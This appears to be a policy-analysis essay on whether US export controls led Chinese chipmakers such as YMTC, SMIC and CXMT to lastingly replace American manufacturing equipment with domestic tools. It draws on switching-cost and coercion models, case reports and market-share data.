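The fab's choice also depends on how long it expects a change to last. Baldwin's *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989) shows that the gap between the two thresholds tends to widen as the unrecoverable cost grows, and that an established firm is more likely to leave when shocks are more persistent. By that logic, a fab is more likely to give up its substitute after a settlement that looks permanent than after a one-year reprieve like the suspension of the affiliates rule.

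### An illustrative fab

The numbers in this example are invented. A fab runs one production step on an American machine. Qualifying a Chinese substitute would cost $20 million, or $4 million a year over five years, ignoring interest. To keep the substitute ready, the fab would have to run some of its wafers on it, which would cost $2 million a year in lost yield. If the fab were cut off from the American supplier, it would lose $200 million without a substitute ready and almost nothing with one.

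Qualifying the substitute therefore costs $6 million a year. It pays when the yearly chance of a cut-off, multiplied by $200 million, exceeds $6 million, which means a chance above 6/200, or 3 percent. The fab can't recover the $20 million once it is spent, so abandoning the substitute would save only the $2 million a year in yield. The fab therefore keeps the substitute until the chance falls below 2/200, or 1 percent.

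| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Expected yearly loss without a substitute | A fab with no substitute | A fab that has already qualified one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1 million | Does not qualify one | Drops it |
| 2% | $4 million | Does not qualify one | Keeps it |
| 4% | $8 million | Qualifies one | Keeps it |

The middle row shows hysteresis. If the risk rises from 0.5 to 4 percent and then settles at 2 percent, the fab keeps using a substitute that it would not have qualified if the risk had never exceeded 2 percent. To get the fab to switch back, Washington would have to bring the risk below 1 percent.

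The threat of a ban can have the same effects even if no ban follows. The fab in the bottom row qualifies a substitute because a cut-off has become more likely, perhaps after the government blacklisted a competitor or lawmakers introduced a bill. If the risk is 4 percent a year, the chance of no cut-off in five years is about 82 percent (0.96 to the fifth power). So about four in five fabs in this position would qualify a substitute and then face no ban in those five years, and the American company would lose orders it had been free to fill. YMTC may have reasoned this way when it began replacing American machines in 2019.

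The thresholds are low because the assumed loss is large relative to the cost of qualification. If a cut-off cost the fab only $50 million, the thresholds would be 12 and 4 percent. The upper one would still be three times the lower, because that ratio depends only on the cost of qualification and the yield penalty. A fab that expected the risk to keep changing might wait longer before switching or switching back, as the firm in Dixit's model does, although waiting is dangerous when the cut-off could come before qualification is finished.

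Purchasing managers can't tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one, so they probably respond to events they can see, such as a neighbouring fab losing its service engineers. This could make the asymmetry worse than in the example, because new blacklistings are reported in the news, while a year in which nothing happens is not.

### When the government expects to be threatened

A government has more to consider than the fab in the example, which weighs only its own losses. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models what a government does when it expects a stronger country to use trade to coerce it.

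The model has three stages. First, governments set policies for their own firms, for instance by subsidising a home-made product or restricting a foreign one. Then the dominant country, called the hegemon, makes demands of foreign firms and threatens to cut off those that refuse. Finally, firms produce with whatever inputs they still have. A firm gives in if that costs less than losing access, so the hegemon's power is the gap between what the firm earns with access and what it would earn without it.

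A good substitute narrows the gap, but a country has to build it in advance, because a firm that has just lost access has no time to create a new industry. Economies of scale make this harder. The domestic substitute improves as more of the country's firms use it, but each firm ignores the benefit to the others, so too few use it unless the government intervenes.

In the basic version of the model, which concerns financial services, the government subsidises the home-made product by the same formula whether or not there is a hegemon. The hegemon's threat leads the government to restrict purchases of the foreign product as well. If the same holds for chipmaking equipment, China's subsidies to its toolmakers are poor evidence that it is reacting to export controls, since a sensible government might pay them anyway. Orders to fabs to buy from a "white list" of domestic suppliers, which companies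 described to CSIS, look more like a response to threats. This inference is weak, though, because governments in the basic model care only about national income, and a government that valued independence for military reasons might issue such orders without being threatened.

In the basic model, every country stops using the hegemon's service because the model assumes the hegemon would take all the gains from trade. Clayton and colleagues call this full separation an extreme case. They also find that the hegemon does better if it can commit to demanding less. Other countries then keep using its service, and it keeps some of its power. In the fab example, such a commitment would work by lowering the perceived risk of a cut-off.

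Firms and governments may also set different thresholds. A related paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), argues that a hegemon can gain by threatening firms directly, because a firm counts only what it would itself lose by giving in, which may be far less than its compliance is worth to the hegemon. A firm deciding whether to insure itself also counts only its own losses. If stopping the illustrative fab would cost its customers $200 million on top of its own loss, the government would want a substitute in place once the risk passed 1.5 percent (6/400), while the fab would wait for 3 percent. At 2 percent, officials would have to push the fab to qualify a Chinese machine. Once the fab had spent the $20 million, though, it would keep the machine even if they stopped pushing, because the risk would still be above the 1 percent at which it drops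 a substitute.

### New generations, learning and old recipes

The example so far assumes one line, one chip generation and a Chinese machine that never improves. Relaxing these assumptions changes how long the American company's loss lasts, lengthening it in some cases and shortening it in others.

A new generation of chips needs new recipes, and the fab has to qualify machines again. Using a substitute on the new line would mean spending another $20 million, so the threshold goes back to 3 percent. If the risk has settled at 2 percent by then, the fab keeps the substitute on its old line but doesn't qualify one for the new line, and the American company is the new line's only supplier. Klemperer describes how Gillette renewed switching costs on purpose, by repeatedly redesigning its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit. In chipmaking, changes in technology renew them without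 anyone intending it.

American companies get regular chances to return to advanced lines, at least where they can legally sell. They get fewer chances on mature lines, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. A 28 nm line may make much the same chips for ten years or more, and once a substitute tool is part of the line's process of record, the fab can use it in copies of the line elsewhere with little further testing.

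Learning by doing works against a return. In many industries the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles, a pattern that Theodore Wright described for aircraft in 1936. The same formula can be applied to the yield penalty of a substitute:

penalty after *N* wafers = starting penalty × (*N* / *N*₀)⁻ᵇ

*N*₀ is the number of wafers the machine had processed at the start, and *b* sets the speed of learning. If each doubling of wafers processed removes 20 percent of the penalty, Wright's figure for labour in aircraft production, *b* is about 0.32. After three doublings, or eight times as many wafers, the $2 million penalty falls to about $1 million. The fab then switches back only when the risk falls below 0.5 percent, instead of 1 percent.

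By this formula the penalty never reaches zero, so a fab that faced no risk would still drop the substitute if the two machines cost the same. If the Chinese machine saves the fab $0.5 million a year in purchase price and service, the saving outweighs the penalty once the number of wafers has doubled a little more than six times, to about 74 times the starting number. From then on, the fab keeps the Chinese machine even if Washington lifts every control and never threatens another.

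One fab might take many years to process that many wafers on a few machines, but a toolmaker can pool what it learns from all its customers. If a second fab starts with a $1 million penalty and the toolmaker's experience halves the cost of qualification, a 1.5 percent risk is enough for that fab to qualify the substitute. A fab that qualifies the substitute because it sees a 4 percent risk can therefore make the decision easier for a fab that sees a smaller risk.

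This account has two large uncertainties. Nobody outside the fabs and their suppliers knows how fast a Chinese etcher, for example, improves with use, and the rate may differ greatly between manufacturing steps. The penalty also depends on how fast American machines improve, because it measures the gap between the two machines and stays the same if both improve equally fast. American companies complain that losing Chinese revenue will reduce their research. If they are right, their slower progress would also narrow the gap.

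Whether the fab keeps its old recipe up to date can matter as much as any of this. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish the cost of learning to use a second product, which a buyer pays once, from costs it pays every time it changes supplier, such as returning rented equipment and renting from someone else. A fab that keeps both machines approved pays only once, but one that sells the American machine and lets the recipe go out of date has to pay again to return.

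Suppose a ban does come and the fab has to run all its wafers for this step on the substitute. The $2 million penalty covered a fifth of the wafers, so the penalty for all of them is $10 million a year at first. By the time Washington lifts the ban, learning has reduced this to $3 million. A fab that kept its American machines and recipe can move four-fifths of its wafers back and save $2.4 million a year with very little trouble. A fab that got rid of them must spend the equivalent of $4 million a year on a new qualification to get the same saving, not counting the price of any machines. Even moving every wafer back would save only $3 million, so this fab stays with the Chinese supplier even though it no longer faces the threat of a ban.

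The American company could still offer to make up the difference, which would take about $1.6 million a year, or $8 million over five years, plus something towards new machines. Sellers in other markets do pay customers to switch. Farrell and Klemperer mention long-distance telephone carriers that made one-time payments to people who left a rival. An American company that had lost most of its Chinese customers would have few full-price sales left there to protect, so it would give up little revenue by offering generous terms. Whether a customer is lost permanently therefore depends partly on how much the company would pay to win it back.

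### Losing exclusivity and losing the customer

In the original example, the fab that qualifies a substitute still runs four-fifths of its wafers on the American machine. The American company is no longer the only approved supplier for that step, but it still has the customer. Public complaints about design-out often confuse losing exclusivity with losing the customer.

Losing exclusivity lowers the price the company can charge, even if it sells nearly as many machines. In the two-purchase model, it could charge $6 million for a $5 million machine because the fab would have had to spend $1 million to leave. With an equally good substitute already approved, it can't charge much more than $5 million. The US government may lose more at this stage than the company does, since a cut-off that would once have cost the fab $200 million now costs it a fraction of that. Clayton and colleagues likewise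 find that a country that controls 95 percent of the supply of an input has much more power than one that controls 85 percent.

Once the American company has lost part of a fab's orders to a substitute, it can go on to lose all of them on a new line. The fab has to qualify at least one machine for that line anyway, so only a second qualification adds $4 million a year. If the substitute is as poor as it was at the start, using both machines costs an extra $6 million a year and using only the substitute costs $10 million, so the fab buys both. Once learning has cut the cost of using only the substitute to $4 million, using both costs $4.8 million, so the fab buys only the substitute. This holds only while the risk of being cut off from the American machine stays high enough. At a 4 percent risk, relying on the American machine alone has an expected cost of $8 million a year, but at 1 percent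 the expected cost is $2 million, and the fab buys only the American machine.

These cases suggest what to look for in order to tell a temporary loss from a permanent one.

| What to observe | Sign of a temporary loss | Sign of a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for existing lines after the risk of a cut-off has fallen | The fab moves wafers back to American machines | The fab goes on ordering the substitute |
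| Machines chosen for a new chip generation | American machines win approval again | The fab approves only the substitute |
| The old recipe | The fab keeps it current and keeps the American machines in working order | The fab sells the machines and stops updating the recipe |
| The yield gap between the two machines | It stays the same or widens | It closes |
| An American discount | A modest one brings the fab back | Even a large one does not |
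| Fabs that have no reason to fear a cut-off | They avoid the substitute | They buy it |

The last row needs a qualification. If fabs outside China buy a Chinese machine, as TSMC did with AMEC's etchers, the machine can compete on its merits, and American companies may never recover that business. But such a machine might have succeeded without the controls, in which case the controls at most made the loss happen some years earlier.

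Outsiders seldom see a fab's yields or recipes. They can sometimes see its orders and tenders, but an order for a Chinese machine doesn't show whether the fab is adding a second supplier or replacing the first. The most informative orders would be those a fab placed for a new line after the risk had fallen and seemed likely to stay low. Chinese fabs have not yet been in that position, because the longest reprieve Washington has offered them from the affiliates rule is a little over a year.

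## What led Chinese fabs to qualify other tools

No Chinese fab has yet had the chance to show whether it would switch back. There is more evidence on why fabs began approving Chinese machines, and it goes back to well before the controls.

### Targets that fabs could ignore

China's 2006 plan for science and technology called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and set up state "mega-projects" to pursue it. According to the Hoover Institution, a 2014 government guideline that grew out of the plan aimed to master chipmaking down to 16–14 nm. The 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025 then set targets for toolmakers, which CSIS lists in its study of allied controls. Before 2020, Chinese companies were to supply half of the process equipment for 90–32 nm chips and half of the lithography machines for 90 nm chips. They were to supply 30 percent of the process equipment for 20–14 nm chips and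 make an immersion scanner before 2025, and make an EUV machine before 2030.

The state backed these targets with money. Its main chip investment vehicle, the Big Fund, bought a stake in AMEC in 2015. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the October 2022 rule.

Chinese toolmakers had about 6 percent of their home market in 2020, so they almost certainly missed the 50 percent target for mature equipment by a wide margin. The immersion scanner due before 2025 did not go into production until July 2026. VerWey (2019), in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, had predicted that China's chip plans would fall short because the country had too few skilled people and faced intense foreign competition.

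Chinese fabs' reluctance to try domestic tools was a further obstacle. In Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war* (2021), a manager at a Chinese chipmaker said that domestic fabs used to buy only the leading machines that Samsung and Intel also ran. "Who would bother to use and try these local-made machines", the manager asked, if they might harm production quality? In Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a former employee of the toolmaker Naura likewise said that SMIC and similar fabs preferred American equipment and would not really give Chinese firms a chance.

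Both recollections are anonymous, but they come from opposite sides of the sale and fit the economics of lock-in. State subsidies made Chinese machines cheaper to develop but did not change how many chips a fab could lose by using a bad one.

Chinese fabs approved some domestic machines early on. Nikkei Asia reported that Hwatsing, which makes polishing machines, said in a late 2020 prospectus that SMIC, Hua Hong and YMTC had already widely adopted its equipment. Although a prospectus is meant to attract investors, a false claim about three named customers would have been easy to expose. Widespread use by 2020 suggests that the first trials came much earlier, before any of the three had lost access to American polishing machines.

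### YMTC before it lost access

Both sides of the argument cite the case of YMTC, a maker of NAND flash that opened in 2016 and began producing chips at its Wuhan plant in 2019. By then, Washington had cut off two Chinese companies, ZTE in April 2018 and Fujian Jinhua later that year. Jinhua, a start-up DRAM maker accused of stealing trade secrets, had to stop its project. YMTC, also a new memory maker, could easily imagine the same happening to it.

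According to Nikkei Asia, YMTC began a review of its supply chain in 2019 that more than 800 people, including staff from its Chinese suppliers, worked on full time for two years. They traced the origin of everything that went into production, down to the screws and bearings inside the machines. They also asked whether each part had an alternative and how long a replacement would take to arrive. YMTC's engineers visited Chinese toolmakers' factories to check the suppliers' claims about where their parts came from.

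YMTC gave each supplier a score for geopolitical risk. American parts scored as the riskiest, followed by Japanese, European and Chinese ones. This supports the toolmakers' complaint that American origin had become a drawback. But YMTC ranked Japan second about two years before Japan's own controls took effect. If other fabs judged the risk similarly, Japanese companies may have won customers from American companies only temporarily.

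After Wuhan's lockdown ended in April 2020, YMTC stationed hundreds of engineers in its plant, many of them from little-known Chinese toolmakers. They worked in three shifts a day to overhaul the production processes and replace as many foreign machines as possible. Small toolmakers rarely get such access to a fab. This episode is the best direct evidence for the toolmakers' first claim, that the threat of controls led fabs to test machines they would not otherwise have tested.

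YMTC denied the report, describing itself as a "globalised company" that did not want to exclude partners from any region, according to Pan's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC denies report*. The denial carries little weight, because a company trying to stay off an American blacklist would have denied the report whether or not it was true. But the report's sources were anonymous, and they are the only basis for the figure of 800 people.

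The campaign had replaced few machines by September 2020. YMTC's supply chain vice president, Zheng Jiuli, said that month that more than 80 percent of the company's equipment came from the United States and Japan, TechCentral reported. Zheng said Chinese suppliers had made breakthroughs in etching, cleaning and coating, but that there weren't enough local alternatives to replace everything.

YMTC also continued to build lines with American equipment. Mark Li, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Nikkei Asia that the company would "definitely" keep buying from American suppliers if it could. One of the people describing the campaign said that managers wanted to know their alternatives and have a "Plan B". The fab in the earlier example does the same when it qualifies a substitute but keeps running most of its wafers on the American machine. Because of the threat, American companies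 were no longer the only suppliers for some steps, but YMTC remained a large customer.

Buying Chinese machines did not fully remove the risk either. YMTC's review found that their lenses, precision bearings, vacuum chambers, motors and radio-frequency components still came from the United States, Japan and Europe. A Chinese etcher that needs an American power supply is still exposed to US export controls. YMTC therefore also shared a warehouse with SMIC and others to stockpile vulnerable parts, and enlarged its legal compliance team to avoid giving Washington a reason to act.

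CSIS attributes YMTC's campaign to fear of future controls. Lost access can't have been the cause as early as 2019, but state pressure could have been. Senior YMTC executives flew to Beijing every month to report to economic officials, partly on their progress in doing without American technology. The Big Fund owned 24 percent of the company. The officials presumably feared future controls too, so the American threat may have motivated both them and YMTC's managers. YMTC's record can't show what officials would have demanded without that threat, because the company had barely begun production when the campaign started.

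### YMTC after the listing

The October 2022 rule covered equipment for NAND with 128 layers or more, which YMTC was already making. Fudzilla reported that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had suspended sales and service to chipmakers in China. American citizens and green card holders began leaving YMTC. An employee told the South China Morning Post that the company was dismissing 5 to 10 percent of its staff across almost all departments. In December the US government added YMTC to the Entity List.

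YMTC needed working substitutes immediately. Pan and Cao report in *Tech war* that state-backed investors gave it $7 billion, and that it placed large orders with Naura and other Chinese toolmakers for a secret project to make advanced NAND using only Chinese equipment. YMTC also looked for Chinese parts to replace those in its Lam Research machines. One person quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* called this a "life-or-death matter".

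Naura eventually supplied one such part, the electrostatic chuck, which holds a wafer in place during processing. Reuters reported that Naura developed the chucks to replace worn ones in machines that Lam could no longer service. This gave Naura an opening in process steps that Lam's machines had been running. But it also kept those machines working, so YMTC could still use the recipes written for them. If Washington lifted the controls, some of Lam's old machines would still be in use, but with Naura's parts in them.

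TechNode (2024) reported that by September 2024, Chinese companies including AMEC, Naura and Piotech were handling more of YMTC's major production steps, although YMTC still relied on key machines from ASML and Lam. YMTC was by then making chips with 232 layers, so the controls had not stopped it from advancing.

The contrast between YMTC's old and new factories is the clearest evidence so far of how switching happens. The figures for the first three factories come from 임 (2026), *세계 3위 中 YMTC, 낸드 장비 국산화 최대 70% 추진…삼성·SK 추격*, and those for the fourth come from Jornal 24 Horas (2026), *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica*, which draws on a Reuters report.

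| YMTC factory | State of the factory | Share of equipment from Chinese toolmakers |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | Running at 98 percent of capacity in early 2026 | About 20 percent of installed equipment |
| Third | Due to start up at the end of 2026 | More than 50 percent of equipment bought for it |
| Fourth | Construction planned for 2027, no formal orders yet | Target of 60 to 70 percent |

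About four-fifths of the equipment in YMTC's original factories is still foreign, years after the company lost most of its access to American machines. 임 attributes this to the cost and yield risk of replacing machines in an existing factory. The factories are also nearly full, which makes testing replacements there especially expensive. Lock-in has survived on the old lines even though the suppliers who benefited from it can no longer sell much to YMTC.

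The mix of machines in YMTC's factories will therefore change more slowly than the mix it orders. The first two factories can process about 200,000 wafers a month, and the third should add 50,000 by the end of 2027. If equipment is roughly proportional to capacity, Chinese machines will then make up about 26 percent of the total, even though they made up more than half of the latest purchases. According to 3DTested, Morgan Stanley put YMTC's rate of adoption at 45 percent, which is hard to reconcile with 20 percent unless the bank was counting recent purchases or only certain types of machine.

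Adoption of Chinese tools also depends on the kind of machine. The Chinese equipment in YMTC's third factory includes critical tools for stacking memory layers vertically, two people told Reuters. Stacking is central to NAND production and depends on etching and deposition, where American companies are strongest. YMTC still depends on foreign suppliers for more sophisticated equipment, including lithography machines and inspection systems, according to Jornal 24 Horas. Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, also describes advanced NAND as dependent on foreign equipment.

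A target of 70 percent would leave American companies very little. If lithography and inspection take a quarter of the fourth factory's equipment budget and all of that money goes abroad, YMTC would have to buy two-thirds of everything else from Chinese companies to reach 50 percent by value, and 93 percent to reach 70 percent. The reports don't say whether YMTC measures the share by value or by number of machines, and counting machines would make the target easier to meet. The target is also only an intention, which YMTC could abandon if the trials go badly.

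### SMIC and CXMT

SMIC seems to have reacted later than YMTC. The US government put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but the company could still buy a great deal of American equipment. The former Naura employee said the real change came with the 2023 export restrictions, when Chinese fabs "had no choice but to work with domestic suppliers". If the employee is right about the dates, a public warning and a partial ban affected SMIC less than losing access to the machines did.

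In the same report, Reuters said that Naura had recently deployed etchers in SMIC's 14 nm production and was testing them on a 7 nm line. Until then, foreign companies such as Lam Research and Tokyo Electron had supplied most of the advanced etchers in China. This progression supports the third claim, that machines improve once fabs use them, because Naura could apply what it learned at 14 nm to a harder process. The evidence would be stronger if SMIC had approved the 7 nm machines. Reuters called the tests an early-stage milestone, and a fab can test a machine for a long time and still reject it.

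The DRAM maker CXMT was still off the Entity List in September 2025, so it has had more freedom to buy American machines. It seems to have worked to keep that freedom. A CXMT executive told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the best approach was to keep a low profile and "grow silently". Comparing CXMT's purchases with YMTC's could help isolate the effect of a listing, particularly for machines that both companies need. The comparison would be imperfect because the October 2022 rule restricted equipment for advanced DRAM no matter who bought it.

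CXMT's expansion also shows the limits of Chinese substitutes for foreign tools. *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*, a Tom's Hardware article, reports that the company began considering a sixth factory after raising $8.6 billion in a July 2026 stock market listing, and describes access to advanced chipmaking tools as the bottleneck. Since CXMT evidently has the money to expand, this suggests that Chinese machines can't do the most advanced work.

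### The 50 percent rule

Officials had begun to set quotas by 2021. A Chinese chip executive told Nikkei Asia that nobody had published a rule, but everyone in the industry understood that at least 30 percent of the production tools for a new or expanded line had to come from local vendors.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that the required share of Chinese equipment had risen to 50 percent. Three people said authorities had in recent months been telling chipmakers to prove, through procurement tenders, that at least half of the equipment for new capacity would be Chinese. Chipmakers need state approval to build or expand a plant, and officials typically reject applications that fall short. They allow some flexibility when supply is tight and relax the requirement for advanced lines, because Chinese companies don't yet make everything those lines need. One person said officials prefer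 a share well above 50 percent and eventually want 100 percent.

China has not published the rule. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists it as a local content requirement in force, but cites the press reports without independently confirming them. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* calls the fab the first leading-edge memory plant built to comply with the rule.

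The rule applies most strictly to mature lines, where American companies can still sell. Reuters noted that it leads fabs to choose Chinese suppliers even where American, Japanese, South Korean and European machines remain available. The rule is therefore a strong alternative to export controls as an explanation for the legal sales that American toolmakers complain of losing.

The rejected applications also suggest that fear alone was not persuading fabs to buy as many Chinese machines as officials wanted. If fabs were already choosing Chinese machines for half of each new line, officials would have had no applications to reject. Seven years after the ZTE cutoff, some fabs were apparently still planning lines with mostly foreign equipment. They may still have feared a cutoff, because a fab can protect itself with one approved substitute for each vulnerable step and some wafers running on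 it, which may come to much less than half of its machines.

It is harder to tell whether the controls caused the rule. The 2015 roadmap had already set a target of 50 percent for mature equipment, so the controls did not determine the number, but officials later began to enforce it. Reuters described China's drive for self-reliance as accelerating after the United States tightened its restrictions in 2023, and Nikkei Asia argued in 2021 that the Huawei sanctions had given Beijing cover for something it had long wanted. The controls probably made enforcement easier by weakening managers' best objection, that foreign machines were the safer choice.

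### What happens to a machine on trial

A fab's first order for a Chinese machine may not lead to approval or repeat orders, and the toolmakers' second claim, that substitutes get production wafers in volume, depends on both. The best measures would be how long approval took before and after the controls, how many processing chambers each toolmaker has in production, and how often customers reorder. The accounts from YMTC and SMIC describe changes in access to production lines but don't give the length of any trial, so they don't show whether approval became faster or just more common.

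Chinese toolmakers did get more opportunities. The chipmaker manager who asked why anyone would try local machines also said that local suppliers finally had "a chance to practice and really upgrade their products". An executive at Kingstone, a Chinese maker of ion implantation machines, told Nikkei Asia that the company and many of its peers had sold all their production capacity for 2021. Since American companies are the leading suppliers of ion implanters, these orders probably displaced some American sales. But the orders may also reflect China's boom in fab construction at the time.

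Order and patent counts can overstate Chinese toolmakers' progress. State-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan, according to Reuters. That averages 2 million yuan, or just under $300,000, per order. An advanced scanner costs tens of millions of dollars, so most of these orders must have been for parts or simple machines. Naura made 779 patent filings in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020 or 2021. The increase shows that it is doing more research, but not how well its machines run.

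The evidence of improvement is strongest in etching. Naura moved from 14 nm production to a 7 nm trial, and it has supplied etchers for memory chips with more than 300 layers. AMEC's chairman, Yin Zhiyao, said at the opening of a new headquarters that the company aims to cover more than 60 percent of the categories of high-end chipmaking equipment within five years, partly by buying other companies, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). A wider range could make later approvals easier, because a fab that already trusts AMEC's etchers may be more willing to try its other machines.

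### Lost access, fear and state orders

A fab may buy a Chinese machine because it can't get the foreign one, because it fears losing access to the foreign one later, or because officials have told it to. These motives usually occur together, but each should lead the fab to choose somewhat different machines.

| Motive | What the fab would be expected to buy | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost access | Chinese machines or parts for the steps it can no longer supply, even if they are worse | Naura's chucks for YMTC's Lam machines |
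| Fear of losing access | A tested substitute for each vulnerable step, with foreign machines still doing most of the work | YMTC's "Plan B" before October 2022 |
| State orders | The Chinese machines that are easiest to use, until the fab reaches the required share | Cleaning machines on mature lines |

Lost access explains little of Chinese fabs' switch to domestic cleaning machines. Analysts estimate that China has become about 50 percent self-sufficient in cleaning and photoresist-removal equipment, Reuters reported. Japanese companies used to dominate this market, and Japan's controls left most mature-node equipment unrestricted. Chinese fabs therefore switched furthest in machines they could mostly still buy from abroad. State orders could explain this, and so could cleaning machines being easier to make well than etchers. Fear of losing Japanese supplies may have played a part, given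 YMTC's risk scores, but it is hard to see why that fear would be strongest for cleaning machines.

Evidence from advanced lines points more towards lost access. Naura ran its 7 nm trial where officials relax the 50 percent rule and American companies can't sell. One of Reuters' sources nevertheless said the rule had sped up Naura's results in etching. This is only partly convincing, because chipmakers had been hearing about the rule for just a few months, and Naura had already reached production at 14 nm, which usually takes much longer. The older 30 percent understanding may have helped, as may SMIC's lack of alternatives since 2023.

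The same reasoning applies to YMTC's third factory. The company was installing the machines by April 2026, so it must have tested many of them before the 50 percent rule reached chipmakers. Reuters reported that YMTC had worked more closely with AMEC since the December 2022 listing. YMTC might also have obtained an exemption from the rule as an advanced producer, but it exceeded the requirement and is aiming for a higher share in its next factory. The bans probably explain more of YMTC's switching than the quota does, although a company partly owned by the state may try to please officials without a formal order.

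Chinese toolmakers might also have won some orders without this pressure. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says Chinese companies are buying more domestic mature chips to hedge against future controls, because the government is prodding them to, and because the chips have become more competitive. The same could be true of machines. Liang and Li's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* describes the rapid growth of memory production as a rare opening for local equipment suppliers. A fab short of capacity while prices are high has good reason to try whichever adequate machine can arrive first.

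### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Samsung and SK Hynix could provide a better test. Both South Korean companies make NAND in China, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Dalian. They can still import American machines, but only with licences that the US government renews each year, so they have reason to fear losing access. They are also less exposed to Chinese state pressure than YMTC, though the 50 percent rule could in principle apply to a foreign company that wants to expand.

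So far, Samsung and SK Hynix have visibly responded by continuing to upgrade their Chinese factories under the licences. Samsung is converting its Xi'an factory to 286-layer chips, and SK Hynix is moving Dalian from 192 layers to 240 or more, according to Jornal 24 Horas. Radar Digital's *Samsung and SK Hynix upgrade factories in China as YMTC advances* (2026) reports that the licences limit how much the companies can invest. 임 cites a report that Washington has put on hold a licence for equipment to expand the Dalian factory, but that machines for existing production continue to arrive normally.

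That hold gives SK Hynix a stronger reason to try Chinese machines than it had a year ago. But SK Hynix also has a reason to hesitate that YMTC does not. Every fault its engineers helped AMEC or Naura fix would improve the machines those companies sell to YMTC, which now ranks third in NAND shipments worldwide, one place behind SK Hynix. If either Korean company approved Chinese etchers for its lines in China anyway but kept American ones everywhere else, the most likely explanation would be fear of the licensing system. If it also installed Chinese etchers in South Korea, price or quality would be a better explanation.

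## What market share and sales figures show

The accounts from YMTC, SMIC and CXMT help explain why Chinese fabs began to approve domestic machines. Market data show more clearly how much business has moved, and for which machines. They cover nearly every large toolmaker but seldom show buyers' motives.

### Where Chinese toolmakers gained

CSET tracked Chinese companies' shares of world equipment sales from 2019 to 2024, and Dohmen and Feldgoise have since added 2025. The figures come from revenue that toolmakers report to TechInsights, which fills the gaps with its own modelling. The figures don't show where machines were sent, so the last column of this table is only a rough estimate of Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in China. It assumes that they sell only at home and that China buys 37 percent of every type of machine, which is roughly its share of the whole equipment market according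 to Silverado (2026), a Washington policy group.

| Machine | Change in Chinese share of world sales, 2019–2024 | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 | Implied share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Up 8 points | 12.6% | 34% |
| Etch and cleaning | Up 6 points | 10.2% | 28% |
| Deposition | Up 6 points | 9.8% | 26% |
| Lithography | Almost none | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Chinese toolmakers gained almost nothing in lithography, the equipment that Washington and its allies have restricted most tightly. If the controls were the main cause of their gains elsewhere, the largest gains should be in the machines that became hardest to import. Deposition shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Naura's share of the world market for physical vapour deposition, which deposits a thin film on the wafer from a solid source, rose from 1 to 10 percent in five years. In atomic layer deposition,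 which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time and matters most at 14 nm and below, all Chinese companies together had less than 1 percent in 2024.

Chinese companies made one of their largest gains in machines for testing simple chips. Their share rose by 24 percentage points to 69 percent, while American companies lost 10 points. CSET attributes progress in testing to relatively low technical barriers, and the controls probably had little effect, since BIS does not restrict some testing equipment. In a study for CSIS, Allen similarly concluded from a Bernstein review of China's 2015 targets that a product's complexity predicted Chinese progress better than the severity of the controls did.

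That doesn't rule out an effect. A ban on a foreign machine helps a Chinese toolmaker only if it has a substitute to sell, so the effect should appear in restricted machines that Chinese firms can make. Polishing machines come closest to fitting that description. The Chinese share jumped from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, just after the October 2022 rule cut advanced fabs off from American machines and service. Nearly all of the gain went to Hwatsing. The timing fits the toolmakers' argument very well, but part of the jump may come from a change in the data rather than in sales. Hwatsing claims its machines were widely used at three large fabs by 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese share of 1.5 percent two years later. The survey may have missed some of its earlier sales.

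Ion implantation fits the argument less well. American companies lead this market, so Chinese fabs had as much reason to look for substitutes here as in etching. But Chinese toolmakers lost share between 2019 and 2024, a period that included the ZTE aftermath, the SMIC listing and the October 2022 rule. Then in 2025 they gained 2.8 points, their largest gain in any category, ahead of 2.4 points in deposition. Fear of a cut-off evidently wasn't enough by itself to make fabs switch, and the most likely reason for the delay is that the Chinese machines weren't ready.

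### Why estimates of the domestic share differ

The domestic share is the part of China's chipmaking equipment that comes from Chinese toolmakers. Published estimates for the last few years range from 9.6 to 47 percent, mostly because they measure different things.

Allen calculated that Chinese toolmakers' sales equaled 9.6 percent of what customers operating in China, including foreign-owned fabs, spent on equipment in 2023. Bernstein's estimate was 15 percent. The Chinese brokerage Huatai Securities looked at tenders instead and found that domestic companies had won about 47 percent of those from Chinese foundries in the first eight months of 2023. JW Insights, a Chinese research firm, put the domestic share in 2025 at 23 percent of purchases and 35 percent of installed machines, according to 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*.

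| Estimate | Chinese share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2023 | 9.6% | Money spent on equipment by all fabs in China |
| Bernstein, 2023 | 15% | The Chinese equipment market |
| Huatai, January–August 2023 | About 47% | Tenders from Chinese foundries |
| JW Insights, 2025 | About 23% | Money Chinese companies spent on new equipment that year |
| JW Insights, 2025 | 35% | Machines installed in fabs |

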